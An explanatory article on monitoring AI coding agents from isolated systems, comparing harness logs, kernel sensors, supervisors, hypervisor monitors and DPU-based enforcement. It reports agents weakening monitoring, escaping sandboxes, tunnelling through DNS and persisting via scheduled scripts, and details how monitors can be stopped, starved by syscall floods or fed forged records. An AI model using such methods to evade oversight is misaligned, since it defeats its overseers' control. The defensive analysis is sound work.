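# Monitoring AI agents from a separate, isolated system

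## What does it mean to monitor an agent from a separate system?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to act on a computer and complete a task. In a loop, the model proposes a step, such as running a command, and ordinary software carries it out and returns the result. Monitoring an agent means collecting records of what it does and judging whether the behaviour is acceptable. Some monitors run on the same machine as the agent, where its commands might reach them. Running a monitor on a separate system that those commands cannot reach makes it harder to tamper with, but somebody then has to get the records out of the agent's machine and work out what they mean.

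The underlying ideas come from work on shared military computers in the early 1970s. They drew new attention in 2026, after AI developers disclosed cases of agents taking unauthorised actions during training or evaluation. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a security company's co-founder, counts roughly 30 such cases from four developers.

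### A coding agent in a virtual machine

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test. The agent works in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs on a real one. It installs a package from a public index, edits a file in the project, and connects to an outside server to fetch sample data. These steps are routine, but each can cause harm. The package may contain malicious code, the edit may change a script that runs automatically on the next upload, and the connection may send the project's source code out.

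The *harness* is the software around the model that builds its prompts, runs its tool calls and returns the results. The virtual machine is the *guest*, and the *host* is the machine and software that run it. The guest is also a *sandbox* to the extent that it limits what the agent's code can reach outside it. *Telemetry* means records of what the agent and its environment do, for someone outside to read. The *monitor* reads and judges these records, and can be a fixed rule, a trained classifier, another language model or a person.

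Ghosh (2026), in *Tracekit Box*, describes a real system close to this example, an open-source tool that gives each coding job its own small virtual machine with no network card. The virtual machine can exchange data with the host only through a few numbered channels, which a program on the host serves. A second program, the signer, decides on each request and signs a record of it. The three steps in the example leave different traces in this system. If the agent starts the installation from its own shell, the system records the connections to the package index but not the command. The edit appears after the job has ended, as a path and a cryptographic fingerprint in a list of changed files awaiting a decision. The system records the connection before it opens, as an address and a port.

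### From action to response

Every such event must pass through five stages to affect the agent: action, capture, export, analysis and response. The connection to the outside server is a useful example.

The *action* starts as an attempt. A program in the guest requests a connection, and nothing has left yet. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) treats an attempt and its completed effect as separate observations. The difference matters if a monitor enforces the rule that no unapproved request may ever occur. The first such request breaks the rule permanently, even if it is blocked, and a policy of refusing everything after a violation will then refuse safe requests too. It is worse if an action takes an unguarded route. Engineers therefore want every action to cross a *mediation point*, where software can record or refuse the action before it takes effect. Ghosh cites an OpenAI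 agent that reached an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that turns names into network addresses, because the network filter did not cover that path.

*Capture* turns the action into a record. A sensor inside the guest can report which program asked for the connection, but a hostile program in the same guest may kill the sensor, starve it of processor time or feed it false data. Ghosh's host program is out of the hostile program's reach, but it records less. For most encrypted connections, it obtains the host, port and server name but not the contents. The fields Ghosh lists for a connection include an address but not the program that opened it. The record would therefore look the same whether the newly installed package opened the connection by itself or the agent's own script did.

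*Export* carries the record to wherever the monitor runs. The record may arrive late, out of order or not at all. Silent losses are especially harmful because a reader cannot tell an event that never happened from one that nobody recorded. Ghosh's system makes losses visible. When it cannot queue a record that it must keep (the queue holds 4,096), it stops the virtual machine and writes an entry that counts what it dropped. *AgentSpy* (2026), a framework for analysing agents' behaviour, instead runs its collector inside the isolated environment with the agent, so the evidence stays there until a program outside copies the files out. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, argues for one-way collection, in which the monitor never queries the agent, changes its inputs or writes findings to storage the agent can access, because an agent that detects monitoring may alter its behaviour.

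*Analysis* is the judgement itself, and its limit is one of information. Ferrando states it exactly. Let τ and τ′ be any two histories of events that could occur, obs(τ) the part of a history that reaches the monitor, and *b*(τ) the correct answer to the question the monitor has to settle. An exact monitor can exist only if, for every such pair,

obs(τ) = obs(τ′) implies *b*(τ) = *b*(τ′).

A more capable monitor does not help when two histories look the same to it but require different decisions. A monitor that sees only the address cannot distinguish downloading sample data from uploading the source code to the same server. It can refuse both, which is safe but blocks a legitimate download. Filtering out events can cause similar problems without anyone noticing. Ferrando notes that if a rule requires approval within the last six observations, discarding some routine diagnostic events makes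 an old approval look recent.

A further difficulty is the *semantic gap* between the low-level events a monitor captures and the meaning of what the agent is doing. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants in a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) workshop raised a version of this problem, saying that ordinary network and endpoint monitoring may miss prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in text the agent reads) and unauthorised agent actions. Even an accurate record may mislead. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies in four other countries, describes a scenario in which an intruder makes payments through a trusted procurement agent. The audit log looks legitimate because the payments go out under the agent's own identity.

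The *response* can range from sending an alert to shutting down the whole virtual machine. *Inline* monitoring holds a connection until the monitor reaches a verdict. *After-the-fact* monitoring judges a connection once it has happened, when data may already have left. Stopping the agent may also not stop everything the operator expects. Lu points out that a program the agent launched can keep running without it, and that someone could configure a program to start a task when a regular signal from the agent stops. A related concern raised at the NIST workshop is that isolating one host may not contain an agent with access to many connected services.

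The monitor itself may also be down. When the monitor or its record is unavailable, a system that *fails closed* stops the action or the agent, while one that *fails open* carries on. Ghosh's system fails closed, so no new command or connection goes through if the signer stops responding. Under voluntary US government guidance from October 2026, operators should have shutdown policies ready for monitor outages and tampering, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

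### Two kinds of protected environment

People use the phrase "protected environment" for two very different arrangements. A sandbox protects the outside from the agent, because the sandbox's builder does not trust the workload. A confidential environment protects its contents from outsiders, including whoever runs the host, because its user does not trust the infrastructure. Engineers from Nvidia and Google discussed both on a panel that Superuser, the OpenInfra Foundation's online publication, wrote up in April 2026.

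The latter is usually a *confidential virtual machine*, whose memory the hardware protects from the host. In Arm's version, a small layer of trusted firmware controls the guest's memory maps. The host still allocates resources and schedules processor time, so it can deprive the guest of either, but it cannot read the guest's memory.

Sandboxes and confidential virtual machines place opposite demands on telemetry. The operator of a sandbox wants as much telemetry as possible and can collect it from the host, but anything the guest reports about itself is suspect. On the panel, Zvonko Kaiser of Nvidia asked whether anyone can rely on a sandboxed agent to report truthfully what it is doing, and Janet Kuo of Google wanted the logging infrastructure completely outside the agent's environment. In a confidential virtual machine, the hardware prevents the host from reading the guest's memory, and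 each record that leaves the machine could disclose information to the party the owner wanted to exclude.

Both demands can apply to one job. Suppose the developer in the example works for a bank and the host belongs to a cloud company. The bank then has reason to distrust both the agent and the host. The host is the obvious place for a monitor that watches the agent, but the bank has hidden its code from the host.

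### What falls together

Whether a monitor is separate depends on what an attacker gains by compromising something near it. A *trust domain* is a set of components that defenders must assume are all compromised once any one of them is. In the running example, the agent, the package it installed, the guest's operating system and any sensor in the guest all belong to one domain. Defining the domain more narrowly would be unwise, because the October guidance tells operators to build controls that assume agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

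*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi et al., 2026) compares three positions for the supervisor, its term for the component that enforces policy on the agent and keeps the log. In the one it adopts, the supervisor has its own confidential virtual machine, through which the agent's storage and network traffic must pass.

| Where the supervisor runs | If the agent takes over its virtual machine | If an attacker takes over the host |
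|---|---|---|
| In host software, outside the sandbox | Survives while the host's isolation holds | Lost |
| In the same confidential virtual machine as the agent | Lost | Survives |
| In a second confidential virtual machine | Survives | Survives |

"Survives" here means the attacker cannot alter the policy or the log. A hostile host can still delay the supervisor or suppress its work.

All three rows also depend on certain other parts working correctly. The *trusted computing base* is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. For Airlock, it consists of the processor, the platform firmware and everything in the supervisor's virtual machine, including its operating-system kernel. For Tracekit Box, it includes the whole host. Remote attestation is signed evidence from hardware about which software was loaded in an environment. It can confirm that the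 expected supervisor started, but not that nobody has compromised it since.

Ghosh counts the guest, the host and the signer as three trust domains in Tracekit Box. That count is generous under the definition above, because the signer runs on the same machine as the host program. Ghosh acknowledges that anyone who controls the administrator account on that machine can forge the signer's records. The signer is separate from the agent, but it is separate from a compromised host only if a witness on another machine countersigns the record.

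### The reference monitor

The standard test for a mechanism of this kind comes from Anderson (1972), *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report to the US Air Force on how one computer might serve people with different security clearances. Earlier defences had kept intruders out, but the new threat was a malicious user who had a legitimate account and could run his own programs. A coding agent in its guest is in roughly the same position.

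The report's proposal was the *reference monitor*, the principle that something checks every reference a program makes to other programs, data or devices against a list of what it may do. Any mechanism that puts this into practice has to meet three requirements:

- It must be tamper-proof, since whoever can alter the checks controls their outcome.
- It must always be invoked. If some programs may skip the check, then those programs have become part of the security apparatus and must meet the other requirements too. (In today's terms, each exemption enlarges the trusted computing base.)
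- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case, and there is no basis for certifying the system.

Anderson applied these requirements to a commercial system of the day, the Honeywell 635 computer running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the operating system suspended that check while it handled input and output for the user, so the check was not always invoked. Treating GCOS III itself as the mechanism would not have met the requirements either, because it contained 200,000 or 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and teams of testers had already broken into it several times.

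Current designs vary in how well they meet these requirements. A hook in the harness that logs each tool call is not always invoked, because a program the agent has started can open a connection without going through the harness. Ghosh's host program does better because the guest has no network card, so every connection out of the virtual machine has to pass through the host program. This guarantee doesn't cover activity inside the virtual machine. Small size is the hardest requirement to meet. Tracekit Box has about 25,600 lines of its own code and also depends on a host operating system.

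A language model used as a monitor cannot meet the size requirement, because nobody can test its answers exhaustively. It is therefore sensible to separate judging from blocking, as Lu's architecture does. Human or AI supervisors assess the actions that need judgement, and simple deterministic controls do the blocking. For example, a rule that blocks access to the public internet works without any knowledge of the agent's plans.

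### Trustworthiness, visibility and overhead

Anderson's requirements concern whether a mechanism deserves trust. An agent's operator must weigh trustworthiness against visibility and overhead, and improving one of the three usually worsens the others. Trustworthiness is how confident the operator can be in the monitor after the agent has turned hostile. Visibility is how much of the agent's activity reaches the monitor, and in what detail. Overhead includes slower work, extra hardware and storage, and the hours people spend on review.

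Airlock shows all three in one design. Its supervisor keeps control of the agent's files and connections even when the agent has taken over its own operating system, which is a strong form of trustworthiness. However, Abdollahi and colleagues don't claim that it provides a complete trace of the agent's computations or reveals the intent behind an action that the policy permits. In their prototype, network bandwidth fell by half or more, while file performance and the delay on small messages worsened by less than 15%. They expect the lost bandwidth to matter little for typical agent tasks, which seems right for a job like fixing a failing test.

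Monitoring can be made more detailed without moving the monitor. Lu writes that recording more detail and flagging more doubtful events may reveal behaviour that coarser monitoring would miss, but also takes more computation, storage and reviewers' time. Lu would reserve this for selected high-risk runs.

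## Can a monitor inside the agent's environment be trusted?

Whether a monitor inside the agent's environment can be trusted depends on how much of that environment the agent controls. An agent with an ordinary user account can rewrite a log that the same account owns, but it cannot switch off a sensor in the operating system's kernel. An agent with administrator rights can usually switch off the sensor too.

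The argument against monitoring from inside the agent's environment is that a hostile agent can stop the monitor, starve it of resources or feed it false data, and that any surviving records are only as trustworthy as the guest system. *ClawGuard* (Gan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that audit logs, system-call records and kernel sensors all share a trust boundary with the agent because they depend on the operating system that runs it. An attacker who gains administrator rights can therefore forge records, suppress events or stop the sensors from detecting activity. The paper's own monitor runs no software on the machine and instead uses radio receivers to pick up the computer's electromagnetic emissions. The paper accepts, however, that ordinary telemetry is valuable while the operating system is trustworthy. This matters because an agent needs different powers to stop, starve or deceive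 a monitor.

### Stopping the monitor

An agent can easily stop a monitor that runs under the same user account as the agent's commands. Linux normally lets a process end any other process of the same user, and the agent can also delete the monitor's configuration or log. A separate account for the monitor removes those options. To interfere with the monitor, the agent then needs administrator rights, a bug in privileged software or a mistake in the configuration. Operators sometimes give a coding agent administrator rights so that it can install system packages, which also lets it stop every ordinary monitor in the guest.

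In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened parts of an internal monitoring system during coding tasks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. Abdollahi and colleagues write that audits have also found agents tampering with logs, but they cite no source.

### Starving the monitor

A process needs no special rights to starve a monitor of resources. *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) examines Linux audit systems, which record system calls (the requests that programs make to the kernel, for example to open a file or a connection). A kernel module captures each call and puts a record in a buffer. A central program, the collector, empties the buffer and stores the records or sends them elsewhere. The same collector handles records from every process on the machine,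 so one process that makes system calls fast enough, which the paper calls a *super producer*, can overwhelm it.

The designer of an audit system must then choose between losing records and slowing down the machine. Three popular systems, Sysdig, LTTng and Linux Audit, limit the collector's share of the processor, so it falls behind and the system drops records, including those of an attack elsewhere on the machine. CamFlow, a research system, lets the collector take whatever processor time it needs, which keeps the records but slows everything else down.

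To measure the losses, the researchers ran a script that started one process per processor core, each making write calls in a loop. They varied the rate of calls over 30-second runs and used eight configurations, virtual and physical, with 1 to 32 cores.

They then tested whether an attacker could hide a real intrusion in the flood. On a 16-core server, 20 simulated visitors used a social networking site for three to five minutes, which overloaded the audit system. The attacker then exploited a flaw in a second website on the server to open a remote-control connection. An attempt counted as a success if the audit system recorded nothing about that connection. The researchers made 120 attempts against each system, first with Linux's default settings and then with a processor quota for each site.

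| Audit system | Records lost, 1 core | Records lost, 32 cores | Hidden intrusions, default settings | Hidden intrusions, with quotas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sysdig | 31% virtual, 33% physical | 98.5% virtual, 98.9% physical | 120 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
| LTTng | None | 71.9% virtual, about 60% physical | 107 of 120 | 107 of 120 |
| Linux Audit | Nearly all | Nearly all | 120 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
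| NODROP (the researchers' own) | None | None | 0 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

Sysdig did worse on larger machines, probably because a single collector thread then had to handle records from 32 processes. Linux Audit lost nearly all records once the script reached 1% of its top speed. The quotas made little difference because the busy site stayed within its quota and the collector did not keep the two sites' records separate.

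Keeping every record also hurt performance elsewhere on the machine. With quotas in force and no collector running, the flood did not affect the second site. The researchers then modified Sysdig to pause any process whose buffer was full until the collector caught up. This version lost no records, but the second site's performance fell by as much as 83.7%.

NODROP avoids both outcomes by giving each thread (a separately scheduled strand of a program) its own buffer. When the buffer fills, the kernel makes the thread process its own records, on its own share of processor time, before continuing. A flood of records therefore slows the process that causes it, while three other applications ran 4.0% slower on average. Across all configurations, NODROP's average overhead for applications was 6.58% compared with unaudited Linux. Like NODROP, Ghosh's system interrupts the workload rather than losing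 records, stopping the virtual machine when it cannot queue one.

Jiang and colleagues tested web servers rather than agents. Their attacker could only send requests to a website, whereas an agent that runs its own commands could run the flooding script itself. A large software build also makes many system calls and might overload a collector unintentionally. NODROP would help in both cases, but it solves only starvation, and it makes the monitor more dependent on the guest. It places its record-handling code in the monitored process's memory, behind a hardware lock and at a randomised address, and it assumes that nobody has compromised the kernel.

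### Deceiving the monitor

An agent that controls the kernel can feed false data to any ordinary sensor in the guest, because the sensor relies on the kernel to report which program made a call, which file it opened and when. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier research in which an attacker with administrator rights exploits a timing flaw to compromise an audit system's kernel module and hide malicious actions. Without such rights, the agent can still add false entries to a log it can write to, or give a malicious program a harmless name, but it cannot make the kernel misreport a connection.

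The same problem can affect a monitor outside the guest if it accepts the guest's description of events. In Airlock, each file request reaches the supervisor with a user number and a process number, which Abdollahi and colleagues treat only as claims by the guest's kernel. Ghosh also distrusts the helper program that his system installs in every guest, so the host limits the size of the helper's messages, checks their format, and records as fact only what crosses one of the host's channels.

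A record that the sensor made before the agent gained control is as accurate as the sensor could make it, and it remains useful if it left the guest before the agent could alter or delete it. A monitor that exports each record immediately may therefore capture the beginning of an attack, including the steps that led to the takeover, even if everything it reports afterwards is false. However, the operator may not know when the takeover happened, and so may not know which records to believe.

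### Four designs inside the virtual machine

In the simplest design, the harness logs each prompt, model response and tool call. It already handles all of these, so logging them takes little extra work, and the log keeps the agent's stated purpose next to its actions. However, the log stops at the tool call, and *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a single shell command can do things the log doesn't record. If the harness runs under the same account as the agent's commands, the agent can also edit the log.

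A monitor that runs as a separate process from the agent can observe more. In OpenShell, Nvidia's runtime for agents, a small process called the broker starts the agent, intercepts every call it makes to open or use a network connection, and passes the call to a supervisor. The broker also restricts which files the agent can reach. It relies on the guest's kernel to do both, and to keep the agent out of the broker's own memory. Abdollahi and colleagues therefore list the broker as untrusted, even though they use it.

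A kernel sensor works at the level of the operating system itself. On Linux, developers often build one with *eBPF* (extended Berkeley Packet Filter), a technology that began as a way to filter network traffic and now lets an administrator load small programs into a running kernel. It works as follows:

1. The administrator chooses an event, such as the start of a process or the opening of a file, and attaches a program to it.
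2. Before accepting the program, the kernel checks that it will finish and that it uses memory safely.
3. The kernel runs the program whenever the event occurs, and the program writes a short record to a buffer.
4. An ordinary process outside the kernel reads the buffer, then analyses the records or sends them on.

The administrator can also attach a program to functions in an encryption library. The sensor can then copy the messages the agent sends to its model before the library encrypts them, and copy the model's replies after the library decrypts them.

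Zheng and colleagues describe the boundaries at which they observe the agent as "tamper-proof". The kernel boundary is nearly so for an agent without administrator rights. A program cannot open a file or a connection without going through the kernel, so a sensor that covers every route into the kernel will capture the attempt. But an administrator can detach the eBPF programs or end the process that reads events from the buffer. A flood of events may also overrun the buffer. Copying the model traffic is less reliable, because a program with its own encryption code never calls the library function that the sensor is attached to.

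A monitor can also misidentify the traffic it records. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an eBPF sensor that identifies prompts and responses by keywords near the start of each message. A program without any special rights could plausibly insert a false conversation into the record by imitating those keywords. The paper's two case studies do not include such an attack.

The remaining design puts the monitor inside the same virtual machine as the agent, in a more privileged layer beneath the guest's kernel. Some processors that support confidential virtual machines allow this. Those from AMD provide several privilege levels within one such machine, and those from Intel can run further virtual machines inside it under a trusted manager. The processor enforces the separation, so an agent that takes over its own kernel still cannot reach the monitor's layer.

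Abdollahi and colleagues describe two research systems for AMD processors. Hecate runs an unmodified guest under a small trusted hypervisor (software that manages virtual machines), with both inside one confidential virtual machine. It can enforce a network firewall and check whether the guest's kernel is intact. VeriSMo is a formally verified security module that checks code integrity, measures running software and manages secrets.

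This privileged layer is in the same virtual machine as the agent but in a different trust domain. The argument against inside monitoring applies to monitors that share the agent's trust domain, and a monitor's location is only a rough guide to whether it does. Abdollahi and colleagues suggest a privileged layer as a substitute for Airlock's second confidential virtual machine on AMD processors, where their own design would be difficult to build.

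A privileged layer can still receive false data. If it reads the guest kernel's list of running processes from memory, a hostile kernel may have altered that list. Network traffic that passes through the layer, however, gives it direct evidence of what the guest sent.

### Which design survives which adversary?

The mildest case is an agent that makes mistakes without hiding them, such as deleting the wrong directory. A manipulated agent follows instructions that an attacker planted in a web page or a package, but lacks administrator rights. A more capable agent controls the guest kernel. It may have gained control through a bug, or the operator may have given it administrator rights, which usually allow it to load code into the kernel on an ordinary Linux system. The strongest adversary also has help from the host, which may happen because the agent has broken out of the virtual machine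 or because the host's operator is dishonest.

In the table, a design survives if the adversary cannot stop it, falsify its records or make it lose records unnoticed. The entries follow from how each design works, not from a single experiment.

| Design | Agent errs without hiding it | Manipulated agent, no administrator rights | Agent controls the guest kernel | Agent also colludes with the host |
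|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log written by the harness | Survives, but covers only what passes through the harness | Fails if the agent's commands can change the log | Fails | Fails |
| Separate process | Survives | Survives under its own account, unless a flood overwhelms it | Fails | Fails |
| Kernel sensor | Survives | Survives, unless a flood overwhelms it | Fails | Fails |
| More privileged layer in the same virtual machine | Survives | Survives | Survives, but data it takes from the guest's kernel may be false | Survives only in a confidential virtual machine, where the host can still delay or block it |

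The entries for an erring agent assume that its task does not give it permission to change the monitor. The OpenAI disclosure suggests this assumption needs checking, since agents weakened monitoring during ordinary coding work. Making the monitor's code and settings read-only for the agent is an easy precaution.

Even a privileged layer offers incomplete protection against a colluding host. As with Airlock's supervisor, the host can still delay the layer or suppress its work, for example by discarding its outgoing records. An operator who receives nothing then has to decide whether the monitor has failed or someone has blocked its output.

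How seriously an operator should take the stronger adversaries depends on the agent. Abdollahi and colleagues point to research in which agents escaped from containers and virtual machines. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that nobody should rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. The company draws this lesson from the July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models continually try to escape from its research systems. A developer training such models should plan for an agent that controls its guest's kernel. For someone using a released model to fix a failing test, an honest error or a planted instruction is probably the more common problem, provided the agent lacks administrator rights.

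### The case for monitoring from inside

The strongest reason to keep a monitor in the guest is the context available there. Bao and colleagues tested this with an attack that ran after the agent had exited. At an attacker's request, a coding agent wrote a script and scheduled it to run every hour. The system's scheduler later ran the script, which opened a connection that gave the attacker control of a command line. Neither the scheduler nor the script was one of the agent's processes.

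The sensor, AgentLoupe, gives each exchange with the model an identifier. When a process acting on that exchange writes a file, the kernel sensor attaches the identifier to the file, and any process that later opens or runs the file receives it too. In the test, the identifiers linked the connection to the original request through 165 log entries. A monitor at the network boundary could have recorded the connection but would have had no direct way to link it to an instruction given an hour earlier.

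AgentLoupe also traced an attack across two sessions by linking them through a file that coding agents read for guidance. An agent in the first session wrote a malicious instruction into the file, and an agent in the later session followed it.

The evidence is still thin, because it consists of two demonstrations and Bao and colleagues have not measured how often the sensor wrongly attaches a label or misses a link. The scheduled script ran from the administrator's schedule, which suggests the agent in the test had administrator rights. If so, it could have switched the sensor off before scheduling anything. The test therefore shows how much a sensor inside the agent's environment can reveal when the agent does not tamper with it.

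Monitoring from inside the agent's environment also slows tasks only slightly. Zheng and colleagues measured an average slowdown of 2.9% across three programming tasks, each run three times. AgentLoupe, which tracks files and connections as well as processes, slowed similar tasks by 4.5% to 8.0%, with five runs of each. Both sensors run on ordinary Linux machines and need no changes to the agent.

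Stronger protection can require equipment that few operators have. No commercial processor had Arm's version of the features that Airlock needs, so Abdollahi and colleagues had to test it on a development board that imitates those features. The radio receivers that Gan and colleagues use must be calibrated for each installation.

This protection may be enough against the weaker adversaries. In one test, Zheng and colleagues' sensor recorded an agent sending a system file containing account details to an outside server after the agent read a hidden instruction. The agent had been manipulated, but it did not try to disable the sensor. If an operator rejected all telemetry from inside the agent's environment because a more powerful agent could falsify it, the operator would lose the means to detect and explain such an attack.

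Telemetry from inside the environment can also cover events that a well-protected outside monitor can't see. In Ghosh's system, for example, a sensor in the guest could report commands and file changes that never reach the host, and the operator could check the sensor against the host's record. If the host recorded a connection that the sensor didn't report, the operator would know that the sensor had missed an event, failed or come under attack. Matching records would prove less, because a compromised sensor could report every connection correctly and still hide a file change inside the guest.

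## Where can a monitor sit, and what does each place see?

Moving a monitor away from the agent usually makes it harder to attack but reduces what it can record. Garfinkel and Rosenblum described this trade-off for intrusion detectors in *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection* (2003). A detector on the watched machine sees the software there very well, but an intruder on that machine can attack it. A detector on the network is harder to attack but easier to evade, because it has a poor view of the machine. They proposed moving the detector out of the watched virtual machine and inspecting that machine from the hypervisor.

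The trade-off is different for AI agents because an agent's plans come from a model that often runs on another machine, and the harness has to keep sending that model an account of the task so far. A monitor between the harness and the model can therefore read what the agent is trying to do while staying out of the agent's reach.

A monitor's view changes with its position, and the clearest example is the coding agent that installs a package, edits a project file and fetches sample data from an outside server.

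### Inside the guest

A hook in the harness records these steps as tool calls. It logs the installation command and its output, the text of the edit if the agent used an editing tool, and the command that started the download. It doesn't record what a command does while it runs, so if the package runs its own code during installation, the hook logs only what the installer printed. An agent can defeat the hook by taking control of the account that runs the harness, or bypass it by acting through a program the agent started earlier.

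A sensor in the guest's kernel fills much of that gap. It can record each program the installer starts, each file a program opens for writing, and whether the new package or the agent's own script contacted the outside server. But the kernel's events don't show why the agent wanted the data or what most encrypted messages contain.

Someone with administrator rights can defeat this sensor, as can a flood of events or a bug in the mechanism it relies on. Abdollahi and colleagues cite research that found logic errors in the check that Linux applies to eBPF programs.

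### The supervisor in OpenShell

An *egress proxy* is a program that every outgoing connection has to pass through. If it runs outside the sandbox, the agent cannot simply end its process, and it can refuse a connection as well as record it. NVIDIA's open-source OpenShell gives this job to the supervisor. Abdollahi and colleagues describe four main components:

- The *gateway* is the only component that users deal with directly. They use it to create agents, set policies, supply credentials and exchange messages with a running agent.
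- The *supervisor* applies the policies to the agent's outgoing connections. Each agent has its own.
- The *sandbox* contains the agent and the broker, which intercepts the agent's network calls.
- The *compute driver* puts the sandbox and the supervisor in separate environments, such as two containers. It also sets up an outer fence that blocks every network path from the sandbox except the channel to the supervisor.

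When the coding agent asks for its sample data, the broker forwards the call to the supervisor, which checks it against the policy. If the policy allows the connection, the supervisor adds any credential the request needs, opens the real connection itself and passes the data back and forth.

With this split, containment does not depend on the broker. Even if a hostile agent disabled the broker, the fence would still limit the agent to the channel to the supervisor. The supervisor also keeps the user's credentials, so an agent that found another way onto the network would reach the remote service without them. Abdollahi and colleagues list this protection among the guarantees of their own version.

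According to NVIDIA, OpenShell's rules can depend on the program making the request, the destination, the method and the path. Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* gives the example of a policy that lets an agent read from an approved service but not write to it. To apply such a rule, the supervisor must be able to read the request unencrypted. It can then distinguish most downloads from uploads, which a monitor that records only the address cannot do. Some uploads can still look like downloads, because a request to read something can carry stolen data in the web address.

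The supervisor has little to record when activity stays inside the sandbox. When the agent edits a project file, the kernel's file rules allow or block the edit without involving the supervisor. If the agent changes a script that runs on the next upload, the supervisor may see only the upload.

An attacker can defeat the supervisor by exploiting a bug in how it handles traffic, by getting a bad policy approved, or by breaking the barrier around the sandbox. Two ordinary containers on one machine share an operating-system kernel, so a single kernel bug could expose both the sandbox and the supervisor. Airlock removes that shared kernel by running them in separate confidential virtual machines.

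NVIDIA has tested policy approval against hostile agents. Biometric Update reports that challenger agents tried to get write access to a protected GitHub repository in ten 30-minute sessions and two lasting two hours. An AI reviewer made 416 decisions and mistakenly approved one malformed proposal that included write access. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect, and no agent wrote to the repository.

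The result is encouraging because a second check caught the reviewer's mistake. But the company tested its own product, and the test covered nine hours of attempts at one goal. The test also doesn't show whether OpenShell would have stopped a well-formed proposal that the reviewer approved by mistake.

The position of the supervisor depends on how an organisation deploys OpenShell. NVIDIA's *How to Govern Autonomous Agents in Enterprise AI Factories* describes a design with two phases. In the first, a company gives each user a virtual machine, blocks all network traffic except to approved services, requires a person to approve any action that changes a system, and collects logs centrally. In the second, it adds OpenShell inside the virtual machine to control individual files, commands and services. Building the outer controls first makes sense because an agent that took over the virtual machine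 might also compromise OpenShell, but the network rules and the central log would still be out of its reach.

### The hypervisor

A monitor in the hypervisor, or in host software beside it, sits beneath the guest's kernel. It can record the guest's input and output because the guest usually has no direct access to a disk or network card. In the widely used Virtio system, as Abdollahi and colleagues explain it, a driver in the guest and a simulated device on the host share some memory. Sending a piece of network traffic takes three steps:

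1. The driver writes the data into a buffer in the shared memory.
2. It adds the buffer's address and length to a queue and signals the device.
3. The device finds the buffer, carries out the request and signals the driver when it has finished.

A monitor on the host can copy each request at the third step. The installation appears as network packets and writes to numbered disk blocks. The edit appears as a few more block writes, perhaps some seconds late, because a guest's kernel normally holds changes in memory before writing them to disk. The connection appears as packets with an address and mostly encrypted contents.

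None of these requests identifies the command, process or file involved. *SoK*, a survey of research on inspecting virtual machines from outside, treats this semantic gap as a fundamental challenge. A monitor in the hypervisor can recover more information by reading the guest's memory, but a hostile guest kernel may have altered that memory. Ghosh's system narrows the gap for connections because each request includes an address and port.

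An agent can defeat a monitor here only by breaking out of its virtual machine or getting help from someone who controls the host. The device software is an obvious target because it must process whatever the guest puts in the buffers. *SoK* also lists a neighbouring virtual machine as a place for the monitor. This keeps the monitor's code, and any bugs in it, out of the hypervisor, but the monitor still depends on the hypervisor to isolate it and give it access to the guest.

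### Sentry on the network card

A *DPU*, or data processing unit, is a separate processor on a server's network card. It handles the server's traffic and runs its own software. An agent that escapes its virtual machine and takes over the host does not automatically control the DPU, so a monitor there can survive an attack that would disable a monitor in the hypervisor.

NVIDIA (2026) announced such a monitor, called Sentry, on 28 September 2026 as part of its Open Agent Safety Platform. Sentry runs on NVIDIA's BlueField-4 DPU. In the full design, agents run in OpenShell on one set of processors, the models run on other machines, and the DPU sits on the only path between an agent's server and its model. Infosecurity Magazine describes Sentry as an optional layer, and Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* notes that it requires supported hardware.

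According to a technical post by NVIDIA (21 October 2026), Sentry uses a proxy called DOCA Tower to end the agent's encrypted connection and read the traffic in both directions. The proxy then checks each request against the operator's rules. Specialised AI models can also classify the messages, either before they go through or separately from the traffic. Sentry combines this inspection with information from the server's memory, so a rule can depend on whether the agent's container matches an approved version.

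In the running example, Sentry could read the model's instruction to install the package, its proposed edit, and the results the harness sent back. It could also record the connection to the outside server if that traffic leaves through the DPU. NVIDIA says the DPU in its newest server design controls all network traffic to and from the machine.

But network traffic does not reveal all activity inside the server. The package's installation code may run without sending anything, and two programs on the same server may communicate without using the network card. WWT, a technology reseller, notes that direct links between graphics processors in a rack also bypass the DPU, as does traffic on InfiniBand, a type of network used in large training runs. These links mostly carry data for model computations, so they matter less for monitoring a coding agent than the activity inside its own server.

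To disable Sentry, an attacker would have to compromise the DPU's software or the system that manages it. DOCA Tower is one possible entry point for the agent because it must process traffic that the agent controls. An agent could also misuse a connection that the rules permit, without attacking Sentry.

NVIDIA claims that Sentry can isolate and stop an agent within milliseconds if the agent tries to cross its software boundary. Infosecurity Magazine, Biometric Update and Help Net Security's *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries* (2026) all attribute that figure to the company, and none reports an independent test. The claim is most plausible for connections to forbidden addresses, which a fixed rule can refuse at once. A fast network card doesn't solve the harder problem of recognising when an agent is misusing an approved service.

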